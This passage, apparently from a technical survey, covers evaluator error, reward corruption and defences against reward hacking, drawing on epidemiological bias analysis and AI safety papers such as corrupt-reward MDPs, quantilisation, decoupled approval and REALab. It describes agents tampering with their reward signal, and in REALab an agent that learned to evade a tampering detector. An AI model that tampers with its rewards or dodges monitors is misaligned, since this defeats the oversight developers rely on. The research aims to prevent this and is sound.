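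The choice of examples for retraining matters more than their number. With a different judge, ten examples covering nine kinds of weakness reduced the false positive rate on unfamiliar text from 30% to 4%, while ten examples selected for how often they had worked raised it to 98%. A developer who retrains only on the most frequent errors in an audit could therefore make the judge worse.

Gupta and Joshi add that a new search found text that still fooled hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The original paper reports better results for the judge used in training. When Li, Wu and Liu ran the search on the hardened 30-billion-parameter judge itself, none of the 807 candidates fooled it. The 31% rate was for the other judge after a simpler form of retraining; with more varied examples, its rate was 12%. Li, Wu and Liu did not test repeated rounds of hardening, and the policy in their main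 experiment was so small that it may have missed weaknesses a stronger one would find.

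## Bias analysis when the truth cannot be measured

Sometimes nobody can supply gold labels, because the responses may be too difficult for experts to judge or their effects may take years to appear. Epidemiologists often lack a better measurement too, so they use quantitative bias analysis, which recalculates a result under different assumptions about the error. The analysis can show how large the error would have to be to change the conclusion, but not what the error actually was.

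### Assumed error rates and tipping points

*Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) describes how to carry out a bias analysis. Researchers write a bias model, a set of equations that links the observed data to the truth. The observed data cannot determine the model's bias parameters, such as sensitivity and specificity, so researchers take values for them from earlier studies, expert opinion or theoretical limits, and then recalculate the result. A simple bias analysis uses one value for each parameter, a multidimensional analysis tries many combinations, and a probabilistic analysis draws values at random from distributions that reflect how plausible each value is.

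Suppose an evaluator accepts 55% of an old policy's responses and 70% of a new one's. Experts once checked the old policy and found that the evaluator accepted 90% of its good responses and 20% of its bad ones, so half of its responses were good. Nobody has checked the new policy. With the Rogan–Gladen formula as the bias model, a simple analysis that reuses the old error rates gives (0.70 − 0.20)/0.70 = 71% good responses for the new policy. A multidimensional analysis gives these shares:

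| False positive rate on the new policy | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| 30% | 80% | 67% | 57% |
| 40% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The new policy is better than the old one wherever the share exceeds 50%. If sensitivity is still 90%, the tipping point is a false positive rate of 50%. The developer then has to judge whether the rate could have risen from 20% to 50%. A rise that large is possible, since in tests by Zhou and colleagues, one judge's false positive rate was 51 points higher for a stronger model than for a weaker one.

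The data rule out a false positive rate above 70% combined with an even higher sensitivity, because the evaluator would then have accepted more than 70% of the responses even if all of them were bad. But every cell in the table implies exactly the 70% acceptance rate that the developer observed, so scoring more responses with the same evaluator would not help to choose between them.

*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) gives a method that needs no values for sensitivity or specificity. It divides the observed risk ratio, here 70/55 = 1.27, by the largest factor by which the treatment could raise the chance of a positive measurement when the truth stays the same. If the evaluator is at most 1.1 times as likely to accept a response from the new policy as an equally good one from the old policy, the new policy's share of good responses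 is at least 1.27/1.1 = 1.16 times the old policy's. A factor below 1.27 cannot account for the whole improvement. This rule is cautious. In the middle column of the table, the false positive rate has to rise by a factor of 2.5 to cancel the improvement, because it affects only the bad responses.

*Vitamin D and Calcium Supplement Use and High-Risk Breast Cancer* reports a multidimensional bias analysis of data based on women's memory of taking supplements. If memory was equally accurate in women with and without cancer, the apparent benefit of vitamin D reversed only when sensitivity was below 60% and specificity below 30%. If healthy women remembered better, the benefit could also reverse at higher values. The researchers considered a reversal unlikely because they expected women with cancer to remember better, but they could not test this with their own data.

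Such analyses are rare. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues cite a review of 565 medical studies, of which 44% mentioned measurement error, and only 7% of those investigated or corrected it. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) add in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* that researchers who leave their assumptions unstated tend to analyse only some of the possible biases, and that analysing biases one at a time can mislead. For instance, a developer comparing two policies might have both a biased evaluator and test questions that differ from those of real users.

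### A probabilistic analysis of hepatitis C records

Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, studied 3,773 patients of a US health centre. Of these patients, 77 had a diagnostic code for hepatitis C in their records, and non-White patients were 1.73 times as likely as White patients to have one (95% interval 1.00 to 2.98). A code does not prove infection, because a doctor may have entered it before a confirmatory test, or the patient may since have cleared the virus.

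The researchers reviewed the charts of the 77 patients, tried to contact them for testing, and confirmed 47 infections. For patients without a code, they used the results of 341 people whom the same centre tested later, of whom five were infected. The accuracy of the code differed by race:

| | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 74% | 93% |
| Specificity | 90% | 92% |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 66% |
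| Negative predictive value | 98% | 99% |

To turn these figures into a range for the risk ratio, Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model for the chance that a patient is truly infected ($X = 1$), given the code $W$ and race $Z$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(X=1 \mid W, Z) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W + \beta_2 Z + \beta_3 WZ$$

The last term lets the code mean something different in each group, which makes the error differential. They then drew the four coefficients at random from normal distributions centred on the estimated values, calculated each patient's chance of infection, and simulated an infection status for everyone. They calculated a risk ratio from these statuses and added sampling error. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median risk ratio was 1.03, and the middle 95% of the values ran from 0.59 to 1.86. The racial difference in the records may therefore be entirely an artefact of how doctors entered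 the codes.

A hand calculation shows where the change comes from. About 16 White and 61 non-White patients had a code. Among patients without a code in the study's validation counts, 2.1% of White patients and 1.3% of non-White patients were infected. Applying the predictive values to the whole centre gives about 6 infected White patients with a code and 24 without, and about 41 infected non-White patients with a code and 32 without. The estimated totals are therefore 30 infections among 1,161 White patients (2.6%) and 73 among 2,564 non-White patients (2.9%), a ratio of 1.1.

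The correction therefore depends heavily on infections without a code, and the researchers observed only five. To have enough cases for each combination of code, race and infection, they enlarged the validation sample 100-fold, which made the predictive values look far more certain than they were. Their simulated positive predictive value for White patients stayed mostly between 33% and 42%, although a sample of 16 patients is compatible with values from about 15% to 65%. An interval for the risk ratio that accounted for the small validation sample would be wider than the published one.

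The sensitivities in the table are for the checked sample, which included every patient with a code but few of those without. By the calculation above, the code caught only about 20% of infected White patients and 57% of infected non-White patients in the whole centre. The analysis avoids this problem because it uses predictive values, but anyone who used the 74% and 93% in another study would be relying on inflated figures.

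Whether a bias analysis allows error rates to differ between groups can matter more than the exact rates it uses. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* (Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) found that 68% of people who called themselves vegetarian had reported eating meat, poultry or fish on one of two recent days. The uncorrected odds ratio between a vegetarian diet and low bone density was 1.11. A probabilistic analysis that assumed equal error rates in people with and without low bone density raised it to 2.16, with an interval of 1.06 to 4.94, which looks like clear evidence of harm. Allowing the error rates to differ gave an estimate of 1.33, with an interval of 0.45 to 3.54.

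### The same limit for a learning agent

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that an agent cannot learn the errors in its rewards from those rewards alone. Their model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, has a set of states, such as places where a robot can be, and actions that move the agent between them. Each state $s$ has a true reward $r^*(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only

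$$\hat r(s) = C_s\bigl(r^*(s)\bigr)$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can be different in every state. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. In the shower, $C_s$ turns any true reward into 1. Elsewhere it changes nothing. The error is action-dependent because the robot's actions determine which state it is in.

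Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. They ask how large the regret can be in the worst environment that the agent's designers have not ruled out. If the designers have ruled nothing out, every environment has a mirror image with

$$r^*_{\text{mirror}}(s) = 1 - r^*(s), \qquad C^{\text{mirror}}_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

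The two changes cancel, so the observed reward is the same in both environments. Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes:

| | Observed reward | True reward | True reward in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A robot that always bakes loses nothing in the original environment but 0.8 per step in the mirror image. The losses are reversed for a robot that always showers. A robot that splits its time equally loses 0.4 per step in both environments, and no strategy has a smaller worst-case loss across the two.

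The general proof follows the same steps. Because an agent sees the same rewards in both environments, it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original, it earns $t - G$ in the mirror image. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original, so that the highest possible total in the mirror image is $t - m$. The two regrets are then

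$$M - G \qquad \text{and} \qquad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$$

The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one is at least half of $M - m$. In the environment where $M - m$ is largest, $M - m$ is also the regret of the worst possible policy. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst agent. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. It has the same logic as the argument by Moya and colleagues about training records that look identical whether or not some accepted responses are wrong.

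The theorem allows every conceivable kind of corruption, which is unrealistic. Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that favour the agent: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high true rewards. They then consider an agent that knows rewards may be corrupt. It treats observed rewards as evidence about the true rewards and maximises the expected true total.

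Even this agent can lose nearly all the available reward. For example, ten states might have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After exploring them all, the agent settles on the state it believes is best, say the one showing 1. It would observe the same rewards if only two states were corrupt, with the chosen state truly worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 truly worth 1. The agent cannot detect this, so it stays and loses 0.9 per step. With $n$ states of uncertain reliability, the loss is $1 - 1/n$.

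This describes the worst case. An agent whose beliefs about corruption were accurate on average would do as well on average as the evidence allowed. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues prefer richer data that let an agent learn about a state's reward from outside that state.

### Why past error rates understate the risk

For two fixed policies, bias analysis works as it does in medicine. The developer can report the tipping point, and readers can decide whether an error that large is plausible. Training is different because it increases whatever behaviour the evaluator overrates.

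Suppose the evaluator's false positive rate is 20% for most kinds of behaviour but 100% for one kind in 200. A probabilistic analysis that draws a kind at random would give an average rate of 20.4%, and its 95% interval would contain only 20%. But if training can reach 1,000 kinds, the chance that at least one of them has a 100% false positive rate is $1 - 0.995^{1000}$, or 99.3%. In the earlier shortcut example, no reasonable interval around the initial rate of 2% would have included the 67% reached by step 46.

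*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) finds a similar gap between typical and worst cases when a program infers what people want from their actions. In the worst case, a small error in the program's model of human behaviour can make the error in the inferred reward more than half the maximum possible. But under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Hong and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely because it requires the model to be wrong on the specific actions in the data. That is reasonable for recorded human behaviour, but training a policy against an evaluator tends to produce the responses on which the evaluator is wrong.

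A bias analysis for training should cover the behaviours that the policy could reach, not only those it has shown. The tipping point is the acceptance rate of the policy's other responses, and a behaviour that is always wrong will spread if the evaluator accepts it more often than that. The developer has to ask whether any reachable behaviour would pass this point, which a low average error rate does not rule out. Automated searches for text that fools a judge can find some such behaviours, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Developers can also respond to this uncertainty by limiting how strongly training optimises the observed reward.

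### KL penalties

The most common limit is the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, in which $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

If training can freely adjust the probability of every response, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales. In the shortcut example, where the policy can choose only between honest attempts and the shortcut, the final odds of the shortcut are $e^{0.5/\beta}/99$. The next table gives the results. Its last column shows what happens if the shortcut is replaced with a better method that is always right and also starts at 1% of responses.

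| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Final share of the rare behaviour | True reward if it is a shortcut | True reward if it is a better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 3% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 11% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 99.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty affects the shortcut and the better method equally, because they have the same observed reward and the same starting probability. A $\beta$ high enough to stop the shortcut also stops the better method.

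For true rewards between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the damage:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)/2}$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, true reward can fall by at most 7 points. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore useful only when the policy has barely changed.

In experiments, KL penalties often fail to prevent exploitation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judge models to imitate a larger one and then trained policies against them. With judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the observed reward rose while the larger judge's scores eventually fell. Exploitation was similar with KL penalties weighted from 0.001 to 0.1. KL penalties can also fail when a reward model occasionally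 gives extreme scores, because making such a response slightly more likely can raise the average reward by more than the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which the gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty. It mostly rose and levelled off under a penalty based on the Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in a response's probability more heavily.

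*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards policies where small changes have little effect on the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty whether the reward came from reward models, rule-based checkers or judges. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that worked without it. The developers of one run argued that moving far from the starting policy can improve reasoning. The paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", since a policy that stays close to its starting point is still optimising the same faulty reward.

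### Pessimistic rewards

A pessimistic reward lowers the score of a response when the evaluator is uncertain about it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates why with two actions, one of which has a slightly higher but much less certain estimated reward. Ordinary training picks that action, although the other is safer.

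Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula. If $p$ describes the plausible rewards for a response, the pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

Suppose an unusual response has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth 0. Its average reward is 0.8, but the formula gives 0.70 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.32 for $\beta = 0.2$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the worst plausible value, 0. An ordinary response that is certainly worth 0.6 would score below the unusual one at $\beta = 1$ but above it at $\beta = 0.2$. The method is close to a probabilistic bias analysis that uses the lower end of its range as the training reward.

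A simpler version subtracts a margin $u(y)$ from each score. If the margin is always at least as large as the evaluator's error, and $\hat y$ is the response with the highest reduced score, then for any other response $y$

$$r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - u(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y) - u(y) \;\ge\; r^*(y) - 2u(y)$$

The choice is therefore worse than the best response by at most twice the margin on that best response. The evaluator can be badly wrong about other responses, as long as their margins are at least as large as its errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves a statistical version of this bound for choosing the best of several responses. The loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number $n$ of human judgments grows, and those judgments need to cover good responses but not every possible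 one.

The margins are hard to find. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of selection, states that the method works if the margin is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. If the evaluator confidently accepts a shortcut, it gives the shortcut a small margin, and pessimism then has no effect. Large margins for everything unfamiliar would block the shortcut but also block an unfamiliar method that really is better.

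Pessimism would not help the agent with ten states either. Any one of the states might be corrupt, so all ten have the same worst case. But they cannot all be corrupt at once, so an agent can protect itself by choosing among several of them at random.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a method called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that maximises its stock-market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution $D$ of actions that people trust on the whole, such as human demonstrations. It ranks these actions by observed reward and chooses at random from the top share $q$, in proportion to how common they are in $D$. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains,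 no action can then become more than $1/q$ times as common as it was:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

If the evaluator overrates actions in the base distribution by $k$ on average, counting only overestimates, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r^*] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[\hat r] - \frac{k}{q}$$

If 5% of base responses to a hard task are right, 1% are shortcuts that score slightly above right answers, and the other 94% are wrong and rejected, then $k$ is about 0.01.

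| Share $q$ that the quantiliser chooses from | Accepted | Shortcuts | Truly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| 6% | 100% | 17% | 83% |
| 2% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Lowering $q$ to 6% helps a great deal. Below that, the true result collapses while the evaluator still accepts everything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects to quantilisation for this reason, comparing $q$ to a knob that seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. Similarly, choosing the best of $n$ responses can make any response at most $n$ times as common, so the risk grows with $n$.

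$k$ is defined on a fixed distribution, unlike an error rate during training, so a developer with gold labels can measure it once. A developer without them can still do an ordinary bias analysis by assuming a range for $k$ and finding the value of $q$ at which the guarantee becomes worthless. This requires knowing the overestimates separately from the underestimates. Carey shows that if the designer knows only the average net error, and errors are unbounded in both directions, underestimates can cancel large overestimates in the average. The quantiliser then has no guarantee, and imitating the base distribution is safer.

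Everitt and colleagues prove a version for their robot. It explores every state and then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least $\delta$. If a share $f$ of all states is corrupt and high rewards are common enough, the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt f$, and the average regret per step is at most

$$1 - \bigl(1 - \sqrt f\bigr)^2$$

With 0.1% of states corrupt, this is about 0.06, whereas agents that maximise observed or expected true reward can lose nearly 1. The researchers also simulated a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

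| Good tiles | Q-learning, a standard method | Q-learning with softmax randomness | Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The quantiliser did well only when good tiles outnumbered the corrupt one, and its results varied widely between runs. Softmax randomness, which favours actions with higher estimated values without excluding the others, helped much less. Such randomness can fail when many actions lead to the same corrupt state, because a random action is then likely to lead there.

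Carey tested quantilisers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. In all three, they achieved higher true reward than agents that maximised the faulty reward. But imitating the human demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilisation in two of them, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. In the third, a walking task, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat imitation. Later work on language models has concentrated on KL penalties and pessimism, so there is less evidence about quantilisation at scale.

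*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. Human demonstrations are a natural choice when people can do the task, but they cannot contain a solution that nobody has thought of, and a quantiliser never chooses an action outside its base distribution. If a better method makes up one in a million responses in the base distribution, quantilising at $q = 0.1$ can raise its share to at most one in 100,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar objection to limited optimisation in general. It argues that restricting an agent's planning uniformly would significantly reduce performance, and does not expect the benefits to justify the loss.

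## Separating actions from their evaluation, and using several evaluators

Pessimism and quantilisation are meant to limit the damage from evaluator errors that depend on the agent's behaviour, without removing that dependence. A developer can also try to break the dependence, either by stopping an action from affecting its own score or by combining several evaluators that make different mistakes. Clinical trials have long used masking to keep a treatment from influencing its own assessment.

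### Masked assessors in clinical trials

Differential error is less likely in a masked (or blinded) trial, where the assessors do not know which treatment each patient had. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured how much masking matters, using 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, masked and unmasked assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed, mostly in the same patients. The table shows how many treatment failures the assessors found.

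| | New treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Masked assessors | 649 | 686 |
| Unmasked assessors | 421 | 563 |
| Reduction without masking | 35% | 18% |

The unmasked assessors found fewer failures in both groups, but the reduction was about twice as large among patients on the new treatment. If the masked assessors were right, this is differential error. On average, the odds ratio for failure from unmasked assessors was 0.64 times that from masked ones (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), which exaggerates the benefit of treatment. The ratios for single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4.

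A few errors were enough to cause this bias. In the median trial with the necessary data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their estimated effects. An evaluator can therefore distort a comparison even if it usually agrees with a better one.

Later work found bias in the same direction for other kinds of outcomes. The Medical Xpress article *Clinical trials with nonblinded outcome assessors have high observer bias* (2013) describes a review of 24 trials that used rating scales. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, nonblinded assessors exaggerate effects on subjective scales by 0.23 standard deviations.

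The evidence is weaker when researchers compare masked trials with separate, unmasked trials. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found no average difference when it pooled objective and subjective outcomes (a ratio of 1.01). *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for harms from medication, even when the outcome was subjective. Separate trials differ in many ways besides masking, so comparisons within one trial are more reliable. *The impact of blinding on trial results* assigns moderate certainty to within-trial evidence that unmasked assessors overestimate benefits, but low certainty to between-trial evidence.

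Masking the assessor also doesn't help when the error comes from someone else, such as the patient. In the study of medication harms, leaving patients unmasked did matter, with a ratio of 0.64 after the researchers excluded trials in which no harm occurred. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that 44 of 52 trials reported masked assessors, but half of the 52 relied on questionnaires that patients filled in. As in the salt trial, knowing about the treatment can change what a patient reports.

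*Blinding in Clinical Trials* argues that trials should use masking because no analysis can reliably correct such bias afterwards. That is a fair description of most trials, which have no gold labels, but it is too strong where gold labels exist for both groups.

A developer cannot hide an agent's behaviour from the judge that has to score it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials with a similar problem, such as those where an X-ray showed the ceramic material used in the new treatment. A developer can still hide the agent's history by giving each response to a rater who has never seen the agent. This would remove the effect found in the virtual dog experiment, where ratings of the same step depended on the dog's earlier behaviour, but it would not remove errors caused by the response itself.

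### Learning about a state from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues attribute part of the problem of corrupt rewards to the fact that an ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. The robot in the earlier example, whose reward sensor fails in the shower, therefore cannot check the false reading against one taken from another room.

One proposal is decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state $s$ receives a report $\hat r_s(s')$ about the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask a person there whether it should be standing in the shower. A state is corrupt if the reports the agent receives there can be wrong.

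Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order, with a question mark where the agent has no report.

| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
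| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only the reward pair (1, 0), because it would require both states to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, every pair except (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent knows that the true rewards are (0, 1).

This works because the reports agree. If the agent instead received (1, 1) in state 2, it would know that one state was corrupt but not which, so the reward of state 1 would remain uncertain. A report from a third state would resolve this uncertainty.

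The general theorem allows up to $q$ corrupt states. Let $S_{\text{obs}}(s')$ be the set of states in which the agent can receive reports about $s'$. The agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if, for each $s'$, at least one of these conditions holds:

- $S_{\text{obs}}(s')$ includes a state that the designers have made safe from corruption.
- $|S_{\text{obs}}(s')| > 2q$.

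Under the first condition, the agent receives a report about $s'$ in a safe state, where reports are always correct. Under the second, it has at least $2q + 1$ reports about $s'$. At most $q$ are wrong, so at least $q + 1$ are right and agree with each other, and a majority vote returns the true reward. The agent must also be able to reach every state, so that it can collect all the reports by moving at random.

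In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the state $s'$ itself provides information about $s'$. The second condition then becomes $1 > 2q$, which holds only if nothing is corrupt.

The theorem shows that learning is possible, but it doesn't promise that learning is quick. The proof bounds the expected time by

$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$ bounds the expected number of steps from any state to any other. For 100 states, four actions and $D = 10$, this is about $4 \times 10^{19}$ steps, although a sensible agent might need far fewer than the bound.

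Everitt and colleagues consider which sources of feedback could meet the conditions. A supervisor can provide a safe state by evaluating situations while the robot is back in the laboratory. Stories about good and bad behaviour can reach an agent in many states and describe any other state. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because it mainly provides information about states close to the current one. In one of their examples, an agent consistently misperceives a person's action in one state, wrongly concludes that the person likes that state, and stays there.

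All of this assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives a report, not on what the report is about. That is reasonable for a broken sensor, but a person who wrongly believes that robots belong in showers will say so wherever the agent is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that errors of judgment need different assumptions.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned this idea into a training method for neural networks. The evaluator gives an approval score $\delta(s,k)$, which expresses how good it would be to take action $k$ in situation $s$, including the later consequences. At each step, the method does the following:

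1. Observe the situation $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ from the policy, and independently draw a second action $k$, the query, from the same policy.
3. Carry out $a$, which leads to a new situation $s'$.
4. Ask the evaluator for its approval of $k$, and read the score $\tilde d$, which $a$ may have corrupted.
5. Change the policy's parameters by $\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

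The agent therefore acts on $a$ but learns about $k$. Ordinary training would use the same action for both.

Suppose tampering adds an amount $c_{s'}$ to the score, so that $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. This amount can depend on the action the agent took but not on the query. An example is a button that adds ten points to whatever score comes next. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the expected update, leaving out the step size, splits into two parts:

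$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde d\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\bigr]$$

The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one:

$$\sum_k \pi(k \mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s) = \nabla \sum_k \pi(k \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

So the update is, on average, the same as it would be without corruption, even if the evaluator has no information about the button.

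Uesato and colleagues give a small example in which working has a true approval of 1 and tampering has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the score. If the policy chooses each half the time, the average scores are:

| Action | True approval | Score with ordinary training | Score with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Decoupling spreads the ten points evenly over both queries, so working keeps its true advantage of 1. But each score now rises by 0 or 10 at random, which makes learning noisier.

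This protection can easily fail. In the same example, Uesato and colleagues also applied decoupling to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value instead of adjusting probabilities directly. The agent often learned to tamper, even though it drew its action and its query independently at every step.

The reason is confounding, a familiar problem in epidemiology. Suppose the policy tampers 90% of the time in one phase of training and 10% in another phase of the same length. Most queries about tampering come from the phase in which the agent usually tampers. Across both phases, 82% of queries about tampering coincide with actual tampering, compared with 18% of queries about working. The average scores are 8.2 for tampering and 2.8 for working, so tampering looks better.

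The remedy is to weight each update in inverse proportion to the probability of its query, much as the audited reward divides by the probability of an audit. With this weighting, the estimates favoured working at more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs. Without it, they did so in 15 runs. Q-learning on approval of the agent's own actions did so in none.

### Experiments in REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) provides a simulated three-dimensional world for testing such methods, in which the agent can physically disturb its own feedback. The simulator stores each score as the distance between two blocks. The agent reads its score from the blocks but can also push or carry them. Moving one block changes only the next reading, while moving the other changes every later reading. Because the simulator records both the stored score and the one the agent read, researchers can measure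 the corruption exactly.

In the main task, the agent earns 1 point for each small apple it collects in a room. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored score and the reading ever differed by more than 10. For the approval methods, the evaluator was a network trained on uncorrupted rewards, with no instruction to disapprove of tampering.

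| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the agent's own action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the agent's own action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
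| Rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a baseline for accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient tampered no more often than that. These results are averages over only two runs, but each approval method's tampering rate differed by less than 3 points between runs.

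In an earlier test on a separate agent, the detector caught every episode with tampering, but it failed when used to train a new agent. Training penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode when the detector was more than 50% confident. The new agent learned to evade the detector by alternating between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

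Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random environments in which corruption could be larger than the true rewards. They counted a run as successful if the agent earned at least 80% of the evaluator's own return. Decoupled approval succeeded in all 1,000 environments, while approval of the agent's own actions succeeded in 35%. On another REALab task, where the evaluator did disapprove of tampering, decoupling made no clear difference, and agents trained with each approval method tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes.

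### Training one step at a time

Decoupling explains only part of the improvement over ordinary rewards. The agents that learned from approval of their own actions already tampered much less, probably because their training was myopic, meaning it used only the score for the current step.

Suppose walking to the blocks makes the agent lose 1 point by missing apples, and moving them then adds 10 points to its score. Ordinary training adds up later rewards and credits the walk with a net gain of 9 points. Myopic training uses only the evaluator's approval of the walk, which is negative. The agent therefore has no reason to look for opportunities to tamper, although it may still take one it comes across. One myopic agent in REALab collected apples as intended until it came close to a block, then threw the block and went back to the apples.

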